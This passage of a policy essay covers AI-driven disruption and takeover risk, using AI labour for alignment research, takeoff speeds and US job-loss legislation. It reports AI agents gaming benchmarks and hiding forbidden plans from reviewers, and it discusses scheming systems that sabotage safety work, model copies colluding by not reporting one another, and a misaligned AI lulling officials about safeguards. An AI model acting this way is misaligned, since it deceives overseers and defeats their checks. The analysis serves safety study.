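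The size of the stake therefore matters more than a few extra years of growth. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund, but Tech Policy Press criticises the mechanisms behind it as vague. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Both are attractive because they adjust automatically, paying little if AI falls short of expectations and a great deal if it takes over most work, just as wages disappear.

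Who holds the shares affects how much power people keep. A public fund would make the government like an oil state, free to stop paying out once it no longer feared its voters. Personal accounts are harder to take away quietly, though a family that can't pay the rent may sell its shares. Neither arrangement gives people much control over AI companies unless the shares carry votes and somebody, perhaps an AI representative, casts them.

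### Which measures repay an early start

A measure taken now has a large effect later only if it needs time to prepare, remains effective once AI labour is abundant, and would not have happened anyway. The assessments below are judgements, since nobody has tested any of these measures in a world with abundant AI labour.

| Measure | Does it need lead time? | Does it last? | Would it happen anyway? |
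|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | Yes, for laws and technical standards | Yes, if companies release their best models | Unlikely |
| AI representatives | Yes, for ways to check their loyalty | Yes, while people have votes or property | Assistants will, proof of loyalty may not |
| Public awareness | Some | Only through the laws it leads to | Mostly |
| Wage insurance and training | Yes, for trials | Only while there are other jobs | Partly |
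| Automatic income support | Yes, for laws and software | Until a permanent scheme replaces it | Probably, but late |
| Consumption taxes | Yes | Until AI companies reinvest most output | Probably, once revenue falls |
| Broad ownership | Yes, especially for large stakes | While courts protect property | Small accounts will, large stakes may not |

The case for waiting is strong for several of these. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem far better as it unfolds, and can then respond with the help of powerful AI. This argument fits taxes well, because a finance ministry whose revenue falls every month has a strong reason to act, and AI could draft the new tax code. Starting early would mainly spare the country a few years of deficits or spending cuts.

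Income support would probably also come without extra effort, since Congress extended benefits in earlier crises. But during the pandemic, many states' computer systems couldn't handle the number of claims, and emergency extensions took months to set up. An extra team that replaces one state's old software could help many families, even if it did nothing for the long-run future. In the formula for leverage, its work raises t, the wellbeing of people living through the transition, and leaves v almost unchanged.

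Waiting is riskier for interoperability and large ownership stakes, because the companies that would have to give something up are likely to grow stronger. Market forces also do less to advance these measures. Companies will build personal assistants because customers pay for them, but an assistant that quietly steers its user towards its maker's products can also be profitable. Extra effort on these assistants should therefore go mainly into methods for detecting this kind of steering.

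As a rough calculation, suppose an interoperability law would cut the chance of permanent rule by a small group by two percentage points, and a campaign raises the law's chance of passing by one point. The campaign then lowers the risk of permanent rule by 0.02 points. In the earlier example, cutting that risk by one point was worth 0.004, and cutting takeover risk by one point was worth 0.005. At those values, the campaign is worth as much as a 0.016-point cut in takeover risk. Nobody has estimated how much the law would reduce the risk or how much the campaign would raise its chance of passing, and if the law would have no effect while companies keep their best models private, the gain is zero.

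## Using AI labour to prevent a takeover

Huge numbers of AI systems could work on preventing a takeover, just as they could on unemployment insurance. But AI systems would also be the ones carrying out a takeover, so the loyalty of those asked to help prevent it is in doubt.

Suppose an AI system designs a benefit scheme that underpays single parents. The parents complain, newspapers print their stories, and the ministry corrects the formula and pays what it owes. Even if the system underpaid them on purpose, the mistake gets corrected because the people who lose money notice. Now suppose a system designs the training that should keep its successor honest, and the training has a flaw that affects the successor's behaviour only once it could seize control. The successor passes every test, and by the time anyone sees the flaw, they may be unable to correct it.

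Even careful review can miss serious flaws. If AI systems produce 1,000 research results, 1% of them have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 90% of the flaws, one flawed result still gets through. A benefits office can tolerate one such error, but a company that trains its next model on the flawed result may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

The trust problem also affects work unrelated to alignment. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra pointed out that a misaligned system might want to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon. It would then have as much reason to do bad work on defences against disease as on alignment.

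Current tests do not reliably show which AI systems can be trusted. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were doing work that OpenAI had assigned them.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith thinks refusing AI help would still be a mistake. In the fourth essay of a 2025 series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he describes a simple model with two quantities. The capability frontier is the most capable AI a developer has built so far. The safety range is the most capable AI it could build without losing control. Suppose the frontier is 8 and the range is 10.

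Three "security factors" determine whether the frontier stays within the range. Safety progress raises the range's upper limit, perhaps from 10 to 12. Risk evaluation lets the developer learn that the limit is 10 and not 14. Capability restraint is the ability to stop at 10, even when a competitor has reached 11.

AI labour could strengthen all of the defences against a takeover. It could do alignment research, or fix security flaws in the world's software so that a rogue AI would have fewer computers to hide on. It could test new models and forecast what the next ones will be able to do. AI is well suited to forecasting because forecasts can soon be checked against events. It could also support restraint in AI development, for example by designing ways for rival countries to inspect each other's data centres without exposing secrets.

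Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor called backdrop capacity, which covers a civilisation's general competence and health, including its wealth, its institutions, and how well its people reason. A country with honest officials and well-informed voters will probably respond better to a warning about AI than one in crisis. AI could greatly raise backdrop capacity if it has time to affect the economy before superintelligence arrives, but a fast and disruptive transition could lower it. Carlsmith doubts that people who work on safety should try to raise it, because its effect on takeover risk is so indirect.

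Two feedback loops then compete. The capabilities loop, which drives an intelligence explosion, pushes the frontier up. In the safety loop, AI that people can safely use strengthens the security factors, which widens the range of capability they can safely use. If the frontier grows by 20% in each round of development and the range by 10%, then after three rounds the frontier has gone from 8 to 13.8 and the range from 10 to 13.3. The frontier is now beyond the range, so the developer has lost control. If restraint cut the frontier's growth to 10%, the frontier would stay at 80% of the range.

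A reader of the essay objects that the model leaves out too much. Each developer has its own frontier and range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. A company may also be able to safely build far less with its real staff and deadlines than it could if it did everything right. Carlsmith replies that he discussed the problem of multiple developers in an earlier essay and deliberately chose a simple model. The objection matters for deciding where to put effort, because a method that raises the range only at the most careful company does not reduce the risk from the least careful one.

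### The sweet spot

AI may for a time be capable enough to greatly strengthen the security factors but unable to take over, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith calls this period the "sweet spot" and considers it a promising time to slow down. Pausing earlier would leave people to do most of the safety work themselves, while pausing later would mean working with systems that could take control. Better precautions widen the sweet spot because they might stop systems that could otherwise take over.

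But waiting for the sweet spot before slowing down is risky. Governments and companies may find restraint easier if they have practised it before, and Carlsmith concedes that people have good reason to distrust a plan to race towards disaster and brake at the last second. The sweet spot may not exist if AI becomes able to take over before it becomes very useful for safety. If AI progresses fast enough, the sweet spot may also pass too quickly to be useful. Carlsmith calls the next stage the "spicy zone", in which AI systems could take over and people rely on them not wanting to.

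Carlsmith's next essay is about automating alignment research, which he thinks is the most important application of AI labour. The goal is an AI system that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify, and much weaker systems might too. People who couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves might therefore still be able to build such a system and then align a superintelligence with its help.

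Critics reply that AI cannot help safely until people have solved most of the alignment problem. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligence, went further. They argued that people are not yet intelligent enough to solve alignment and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. That would probably require a long global pause in AI development. Carlsmith supports careful research on enhancement but doubts that governments can agree on such a pause, so he thinks plans that rely on one bear a heavy burden of proof.

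### Can people check the work?

Even an AI system with no plan to seize power might produce bad alignment research. It might tell its users what they want to hear, cheat on the test that measures its success, or hand over a result that nobody knows how to judge.

How serious this problem is depends on the type of research. Some alignment work tries to improve a number, such as how often a model lies under pressure. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which an explanation predicts the result of the next experiment. But some work is conceptual, such as an argument about why a future system might seek power, and people can check it only by thinking and arguing. Centuries of disagreement in philosophy suggest that people are not very good at checking such arguments.

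Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first and use much of it to improve the checks on conceptual research. AI systems could run hundreds of experiments on which methods help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, such as splitting a question into small parts or listening to two AI systems debate it. Businesses would also pay for better checks, because a company that wants AI to do biology has to check the results. But if AI automates AI research before it automates biology, this investment may arrive late.

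These methods may also have limits. Carlsmith compares the worst case to untrained online workers assessing a new result in string theory. Breaking the job into small tasks might not help them much. He answers that people would only need to judge research on the level of what top human experts produce, which should be much easier than judging superhuman research. One commenter worries more specifically that AI might produce a theory of how a model's mind works that makes many correct predictions but contains a small error that could lead to a loss of control.

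### When the researchers may be saboteurs

An AI system is scheming if it hides its real aims while working to gain power. A scheming system might do excellent work on making AI more capable but subtly poor work on making it safe, or pretend that it can't do safety research.

Carlsmith thinks the first systems able to automate alignment research may not be schemers. If they arrive soon, they will probably resemble the models of 2025, which he thought were unlikely to be scheming. The research might also need only systems that complete short tasks and have no long-term goals. Anthropic's experience with its audits makes this less reassuring, although a model can be severely misaligned without having a long-term plan.

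If the systems do scheme, researchers might detect it by examining a model's internal workings, or by training small models to scheme and studying them. As a last resort, they could put known schemers to work on problems where people can verify every result, while blocking any chance of escape. Carlsmith says this option should scare us, and that a developer heading for it should look for another plan first. A developer who did try it would aim to get enough research out of the schemers to replace them with systems that don't scheme.

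Another objection is that any AI capable enough to help would also be capable enough to take over. Carlsmith replies that a system at the level of a human expert is much weaker than a superintelligence, so it is less likely to be able to take over. This is convincing for one system, but a company would run enormous numbers of them, and Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

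Carlsmith has no clever answer to the practical objections. AIs may acquire the skills that safety work needs later than the skills that speed up AI development. Alignment is a young field with few examples to train AIs on, and somebody has to do the dull work of building the tools. Companies may also give the research too little time, computing power and money, which they can avoid only by funding it and slowing down.

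### Which loop will be stronger?

Some critics deny that there is a safety loop comparable to the capabilities loop. Companies profit from using AI to build better AI, so they do it without encouragement. Better AI improves safety only if somebody chooses to use it for safety work and checks what it produces. On this view, every advance in capability widens the gap between capability and safety, and only a halt would let safety catch up. Carlsmith acknowledges that holding capability back would also stall the safety loop, because the loop would stop receiving more capable AI workers.

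Defenders of the plan can answer that safety research only needs enough labour, even if capability research gets more. Suppose a company can run the equivalent of 3 million top researchers and assigns 20% of them to safety. In two months they would do 100,000 years of research (3,000,000 × 0.2 ÷ 6), as much as 10,000 people would do in ten years. That might be plenty, unless the work needs very large experiments or the next generation of AI arrives within weeks. But the calculation assumes that all these systems are aligned and try hard even where nobody can check their work. The critics doubt this, so the two sides disagree mostly about the first generation of AI researchers and much less about what happens afterwards.

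A rough forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* supports the critics on timing. It scores five areas of safety research and five areas of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including task length, the need for original ideas and how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. A higher score means AI should speed up the area sooner. The weighted average is 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capability. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, and building the software around AI agents scores highest, at 7.35.

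The forecast was made in about a week, with weights chosen by judgement and scores taken partly from language models, so its exact numbers mean little. The main cause of the gap, that safety results are harder to check than capability results, is more informative. If both were equally easy to check and everything else stayed the same, the average score for safety would rise by about 1.18 points, closing about 95% of the gap.

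One reader disputes how long the advantage of capability research will last. Once AI systems handle most week-long tasks, developers may have to wait weeks to measure an improvement, while much alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The author had scored the two fields about equally on this point. If the reader is right, safety research might start to catch up just as AI becomes able to do long projects.

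### Cotra's crunch time

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period that begins when AI has automated all or nearly all AI research at the leading companies. Progress that would otherwise take ten years or more might then take a year or two. She wants society to redirect as much AI labour as possible during this period away from improving AI and towards protecting people from later generations of AI.

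Alignment is the foundation of her plan, because it determines whether people can rely on the rest of the work. AI could also find and repair flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them, and help detect new diseases and design treatments. It could help people reason and bargain, for instance by finding a policy that most voters like or a treaty that both the United States and China would sign. AI labour during crunch time would therefore help address disruption as well as takeover.

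Cotra compares using AI labour to prevent a takeover to police using cars to catch criminals who use cars. People often find it easier to imagine the dangers of a new technology than the defences it makes possible. But the police had decades to get used to cars, whereas crunch time might last only twelve months.

Her plan assumes that people notice when crunch time begins, that they then have at least six months to a year before AI becomes uncontrollable, and that AI develops useful skills in a convenient order. A system might be very good at making the next model learn faster but useless for everything else. Its owners would know that crunch time had begun, but they could not use the system for defence. Cotra notes that AI helps her friends in machine-learning research much more than it helps her with grant decisions and strategy. Fortunately, much safety research looks like machine-learning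 research. Philosophy and negotiation are less similar to it, although AI systems that are good at AI research could work on improving those skills too.

The plan is compatible with a pause. Companies can choose how much AI labour goes into improving AI, anywhere from all of it, as might happen by default, to none, as in a full pause. Cotra would prefer to stretch the transition from one year to ten or twenty, and to move forward slowly rather than stop and then jump ahead.

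She thinks this is most likely to fail because companies won't do it. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI for safety as it improved, but that none had given a figure for the share of their AI labour that would go to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign only 100 of them (0.1%) to safety because its competitors are close behind. At the 6% that Anthropic reported for its sample week in July, it would assign 6,000, but nothing requires the company to maintain that share.

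A law could set a minimum share for safety research, but inspectors would have to decide what counts, and companies could relabel their projects to qualify. If companies agreed on a share among themselves, they might break competition law. Cotra suggests that companies increase the share steadily as AI improves, since large organisations find it hard to change direction suddenly.

Charitable funders face a similar problem. Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, where over 80% of grant money paid for people's salaries. During crunch time, most of that money might be better spent on AI labour. But the leading AI company might keep its best models to itself, or computing power might become too expensive. A funder can prepare for high prices by owning chips, or shares in companies that gain value as computing prices rise. It also needs a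 way to decide quickly on very large grants, because a process that starts with a junior employee and passes through several managers does not suit a billion-dollar decision.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic has tested AI agents on alignment problems that have a clear measure of success. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it possibly could.

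Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems the agents had not seen and 0.47 on programming. However, Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system. Some agents tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and instructed the strong model to pick that answer.

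Other work has tried to repair specific faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a larger study that followed in August, reports on agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking.

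For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes, so an improvement from 40% to 85% scores 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

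The agents found improvements for all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. These averages exaggerate the agents' lead because they compare the result of a long search with a typical first attempt. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal.

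Even comparing the best human result with the best agent result is uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic therefore treats the results as evidence for a division of labour, in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

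The check on general abilities was also fairly weak because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and for five of the failures they lost between 9.5 and 12 points, but they still passed the check.

An early test on a much larger model came closer to the real task. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

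Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent tested the same model again, hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But copies of Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and looked for cheating afterwards. If they all had the same hidden aim, one copy might not report another. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

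These experiments are good evidence that AI can repair failures people already know how to measure. They are much weaker evidence about takeover, because no benchmark shows what a system would do if it had a real chance to seize control. Chen and colleagues warn that agents cannot work on failures too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for them.

### What people need to do first

Some of today's alignment research gets a large discount because AI labour would probably redo it in time. If someone spends a year finding a better fix for sycophancy, AI agents may later find an equally good one in a day, so q is close to 1.

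Supplying the agents with ideas may not help much either. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends that people write detailed research proposals for AI to carry out. But Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In the April experiment, Anthropic found that prescribing a fixed workflow made the agents much less successful. Proposals may still be valuable for conceptual problems, where agents have no score to guide them.

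Building tests looks more promising. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for a single benchmark, the method they produced did not carry over to new situations, so people need several good tests for each failure. Tests that expose sabotage or hidden aims are especially valuable because they make all later AI research more trustworthy. Developers also have to build these tests early, because if they leave the work to AI systems they don't yet trust, they won't know whether to believe the tests.

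Testing whether AI labour can be trusted achieves little if companies assign hardly any of that labour to safety. Suppose AI labour would cut the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points if people can trust it and companies assign enough of it to safety. If there is an 80% chance that people can trust it, and a 20% chance that companies then assign enough, the expected cut is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 points. Raising the first probability to 90% adds 0.2 points to the expected cut, while raising the second to 30% adds 0.8 points. If the two starting probabilities were reversed, a 10-point increase from better tests would add four times as much as a 10-point increase from better commitments.

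Cotra's view is closer to the first case. She is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems without fully trusting them, which implies that extra effort should go into persuading companies to commit to a share. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put the chance that the systems can be trusted so low that neither measure would achieve much, leaving restraint as the remaining option. Carlsmith considers both problems serious, so someone who agrees with him has reason to work on the one that fewer people are addressing.

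Commitments, like tests, are more useful if they come early. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time begins. A company that waits until then to consider what share of its AI labour to spend on preventing a takeover would have to decide whether to give up its lead. If it had already been raising that share every year, it would only have to continue.

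## How speed changes who acts and when

People may have years to use capable AI labour for defence before any system could take over if AI improves gradually, but only weeks if it improves suddenly. Even a company that has planned for this period needs enough time to carry out its plan. Speed also affects who acts, because voters, ministers and most companies respond to problems they can see, and those problems may not appear early enough if progress is sudden.

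### Two kinds of speed

Sarma and colleagues separate the speed of capability growth from the speed of diffusion, because someone can expect rapid progress in laboratories and still expect the economy to change slowly.

A common definition of a slow rise in AI capability is based on economic growth. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls the rise slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" rise would be extremely fast by historical standards.

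The evidence on how quickly AI will spread is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, yet a study of the Danish labour market found very little effect up to early 2024. Factories and homes used electricity for decades before it measurably raised productivity. People who expect AI to spread faster argue that very capable AI could solve the problems that delay its own adoption. Laws, liability and a shortage of robots could still slow adoption.

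The two speeds can combine in four ways. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has lived through any of the fast cases.

| Capability | Diffusion | Danger that appears first | Who notices | Useful AI labour before takeover is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | Takeover, or a power grab by people with secret access | Mainly staff at AI companies | Weeks or months, inside a few companies |
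| Fast | Fast | Disruption, with takeover close behind | Everyone, with little time to respond | Weeks or months, in many organisations |
| Slow | Fast | Disruption | Workers, employers and voters | Years, in many organisations |
| Slow | Slow | Mild disruption | Mainly specialists | Years, though few organisations use it |

If capability rises fast but spreads slowly, a company might automate its research in March and have systems far beyond anything on sale by December. Offices would still be using last year's model, and a minister checking the unemployment figures would see nothing unusual. Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders would learn little until the company decided to release something. The company would also decide whether to use any of its AI labour for safety work.

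If AI is also adopted quickly, the minister hears about it every day, mostly from people who have lost their jobs. The officials who might have worked on takeover risk are busy with benefit claims, and the same AI systems already run the payments. Many organisations could use AI for defence, but they would have to trust it before anyone had time to test it properly.

AI could spread quickly even if the best systems stopped improving, because running them is getting cheaper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so small firms could afford abilities that only a few laboratories can afford now. Costs could fall more slowly if useful work needs ever larger models.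 If AI does spread quickly without becoming more capable, there is a stronger case for putting extra effort into disruption than into takeover, because people would lose their jobs while AI remained unable to take over, and governments would have years to use AI labour to prevent a takeover.

When both speeds are slow, firms reorganise over decades, and many workers retire before AI replaces them. The main risk is complacency. After ten uneventful years, a government might close the office that was preparing for a faster rise.

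### A takeover before the economy speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates* that AI might become powerful enough to take over before it causes an economic boom. He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before any visible seizure of power.

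Kokotajlo argues that AI capabilities would cause both the boom and the point of no return, but that different capabilities might cause each, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two events to arrive together has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match.

He gives several reasons why the boom might come second. The first very capable systems may be expensive. A system that costs $1 million a day could be worth the money to a political faction as a secret adviser, but no firm would use it to replace a clerk. Economic growth also requires new products and factories, which take years to design and build. Conquest can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in only two years.

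A misaligned system might not need to conquer anyone at first. It could convince officials that the existing safeguards work and that people who want more are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, so the system would only have to support them, and could then wait.

Kokotajlo also points to colonial history. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison and says his arguments are not conclusive, since the point of no return could also come during the economic boom or years after it.

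The argument is a convincing warning against waiting for economic statistics, but a much weaker forecast. If costs fall fourfold a year, the adviser that costs $1 million a day would cost about $1,000 a day after five years, a price some firms would pay for expert work. A takeover that relied on this gap would have to happen before it closed.

Misleading the opponents of a misaligned AI would also be harder now. Kokotajlo described them as a tiny group of researchers who write blog posts. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month, with more than two dozen members.

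### The returns to research effort

A number that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r, helps determine how long people could use AI labour for safety before takeover became possible. Once AI systems do all AI research, r measures how fast their workforce grows relative to how fast new discoveries become harder. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

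Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ ÷ β is above 1.

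Chan and colleagues take their figures from a study by Ho and Whitfill, which used historical data on three fields of AI research. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

If the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The pace increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

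The same figures give a rough estimate of how long the sweet spot might last. If AI becomes very useful for safety research three doublings before it could take over, the sweet spot would last 13.5 months at today's pace. It would last 10.5 months if full automation began at the start of that period, and only about a month if the pace had already increased tenfold.

In the model, the AI workforce would by that month be about 360 times its size at full automation (2^8.5), so even in a tenth of the time it could do about 36 times as much work. But human reviewers would have only about a month to check work they might otherwise have had more than a year to examine. A fast rise therefore makes it more valuable to prepare tests and decision rules in advance.

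All of this depends on r, which is very uncertain. Under the model, r has a 90% chance of being between 0.73 and 2.09 in the first field, 0.38 and 2.71 in the second, and 1.07 and 3.21 in the third. The first two ranges include values below 1, for which progress would fade. If r is above 1 but the difference between λ and β is half as large, the tenfold increase takes about 32 months instead of 17.

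The estimate of λ also looks high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. Computing power grew during the same period, and Chan and colleagues warn that this growth may have caused some of the progress attributed to research, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true r could also be higher.

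### What could slow the acceleration

The 17-month figure assumes there are no other obstacles. The most direct one is computing power, because AI researchers have to run experiments. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers can learn a good deal from very small experiments, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has enough data to settle how much.

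Training data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, since a computer can check the answers quickly. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require an experiment that takes weeks. AI might therefore become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give people more time to respond.

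One theoretical study found that an intelligence explosion is possible even if some research tasks resist automation, as long as automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. But nobody knows which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much they would slow the rest.

Long training runs are the last obstacle. If a year's progress takes five weeks, methods will be out of date long before a three-month run ends. Developers could instead keep improving an existing model, or find ways to train a new one with less computing power. Neither approach has a known limit, but there is no evidence that either would work at close to ten times today's pace.

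Any of these obstacles could slow a fast rise. This would help people preparing for either danger, but it would also bring many more people into the work.

### Who does the work

In a fast rise, takeover risk never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. Buck Shlegeris argued this in 2022 in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. In a slow rise, weaker systems misbehave first, which gives companies commercial reasons to fix many of the failures. Their researchers far outnumber the people who worried early.

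If few others will help, a researcher can pick an important technical problem and try to solve it, but if industry will help, she has to predict which problems it will miss. For example, Shlegeris expects companies to use AI systems to check other AI systems even if safety researchers don't propose it, because the idea is obvious. Outsiders would add more by finding out where such checks stop working.

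Suppose that 500 people would work on preventing takeover in a fast rise and 10,000 in a slow one, and that a fast rise has a 20% chance. If every doubling of effort achieves the same amount, an extra person's expected contribution is proportional to 0.2 ÷ 500 = 0.0004 in the fast case and 0.8 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00008 in the slow one. The expected contribution would be five times as large in the fast case, even though that case is only a quarter as likely. This advantage disappears if a doubling of effort achieves only a fifth as much in a fast rise, which is possible because there is so little time. Taylor and MacAskill face a similar trade-off when they compare timelines.

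Having more people work on safety does not guarantee it. Researchers who expect a takeover at almost any speed of AI progress argue that the first system able to seize control will still be new, so lessons from weaker systems might not apply to it, even if many people had years to learn them. Others reply that those years would let people study and use nearly human-level AI, which should greatly improve the odds of avoiding a takeover.

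Societal disruption starts with more people ready to respond than AI takeover does. Labour ministries and trade unions already deal with lost jobs, and workers who are dismissed can tell that something is wrong without understanding AI. The faster AI spreads, the more voters feel its effects and the more politicians want to help. By Shlegeris's reasoning, extra effort adds the most if it goes towards unemployment before layoffs begin, or towards problems that voters do not notice.

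Voters may not notice the societal disruptions that could be as serious as an AI takeover. Plotters hide a coup until it starts, and people who slowly lose political influence may overlook the loss if they are also getting richer. These dangers could attract as little attention as AI takeover does when AI capability rises quickly.

### Attention does not guarantee good policy

Public pressure can also produce bad laws, or laws that treat only a symptom. SunStar's *Bill seeks safeguards for workers displaced by AI* describes a Philippine Senate bill that would require employers to give the government six months' notice before replacing staff with AI. Employers would also have to pay each dismissed worker at least two months' salary for every year of service.

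That would help people who already have jobs. But in the American payroll data, the gap in young people's employment comes from firms hiring fewer beginners, and severance pay doesn't help people who aren't hired. The bill might even make firms more cautious about hiring, since each new employee would cost more to dismiss.

Data centres in the United States are a clearer example. They are among the few parts of the AI industry that the public can see. One campaigner told Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, that the centres represent both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. But a county that refuses a data centre does not protect its clerks' jobs, because the AI that replaces them can run elsewhere.

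A politician can also respond to pressure without doing much. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. As opposition grew, he said Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost the November election to an opponent who said the pause was in name only.

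Attention can still help. Bad early proposals can improve, and a legislature that is already debating unemployment will act sooner than one that has never discussed it. But the number of people who care about a problem is a poor measure of how much useful work they are doing on it.

### The response to job loss in 2026

American politicians began to respond to AI job losses before mass layoffs happened. In July, two senators from different parties asked for better data on AI and work (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026). In August, Rep. Greg Casar's office announced a House bill against mass unemployment caused by AI (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

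Senate Democrats followed in October with a bill from Ron Wyden to expand unemployment insurance. According to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, it would cover more kinds of workers and set national minimum standards. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26. In the earlier example, where AI displaces 80 people in a workforce of 1,000 and half of them stop looking for work, the official rate is 8.6%, which would trigger the longer benefits. If two more people stopped looking, the rate would fall to about 8.46%, below the threshold.

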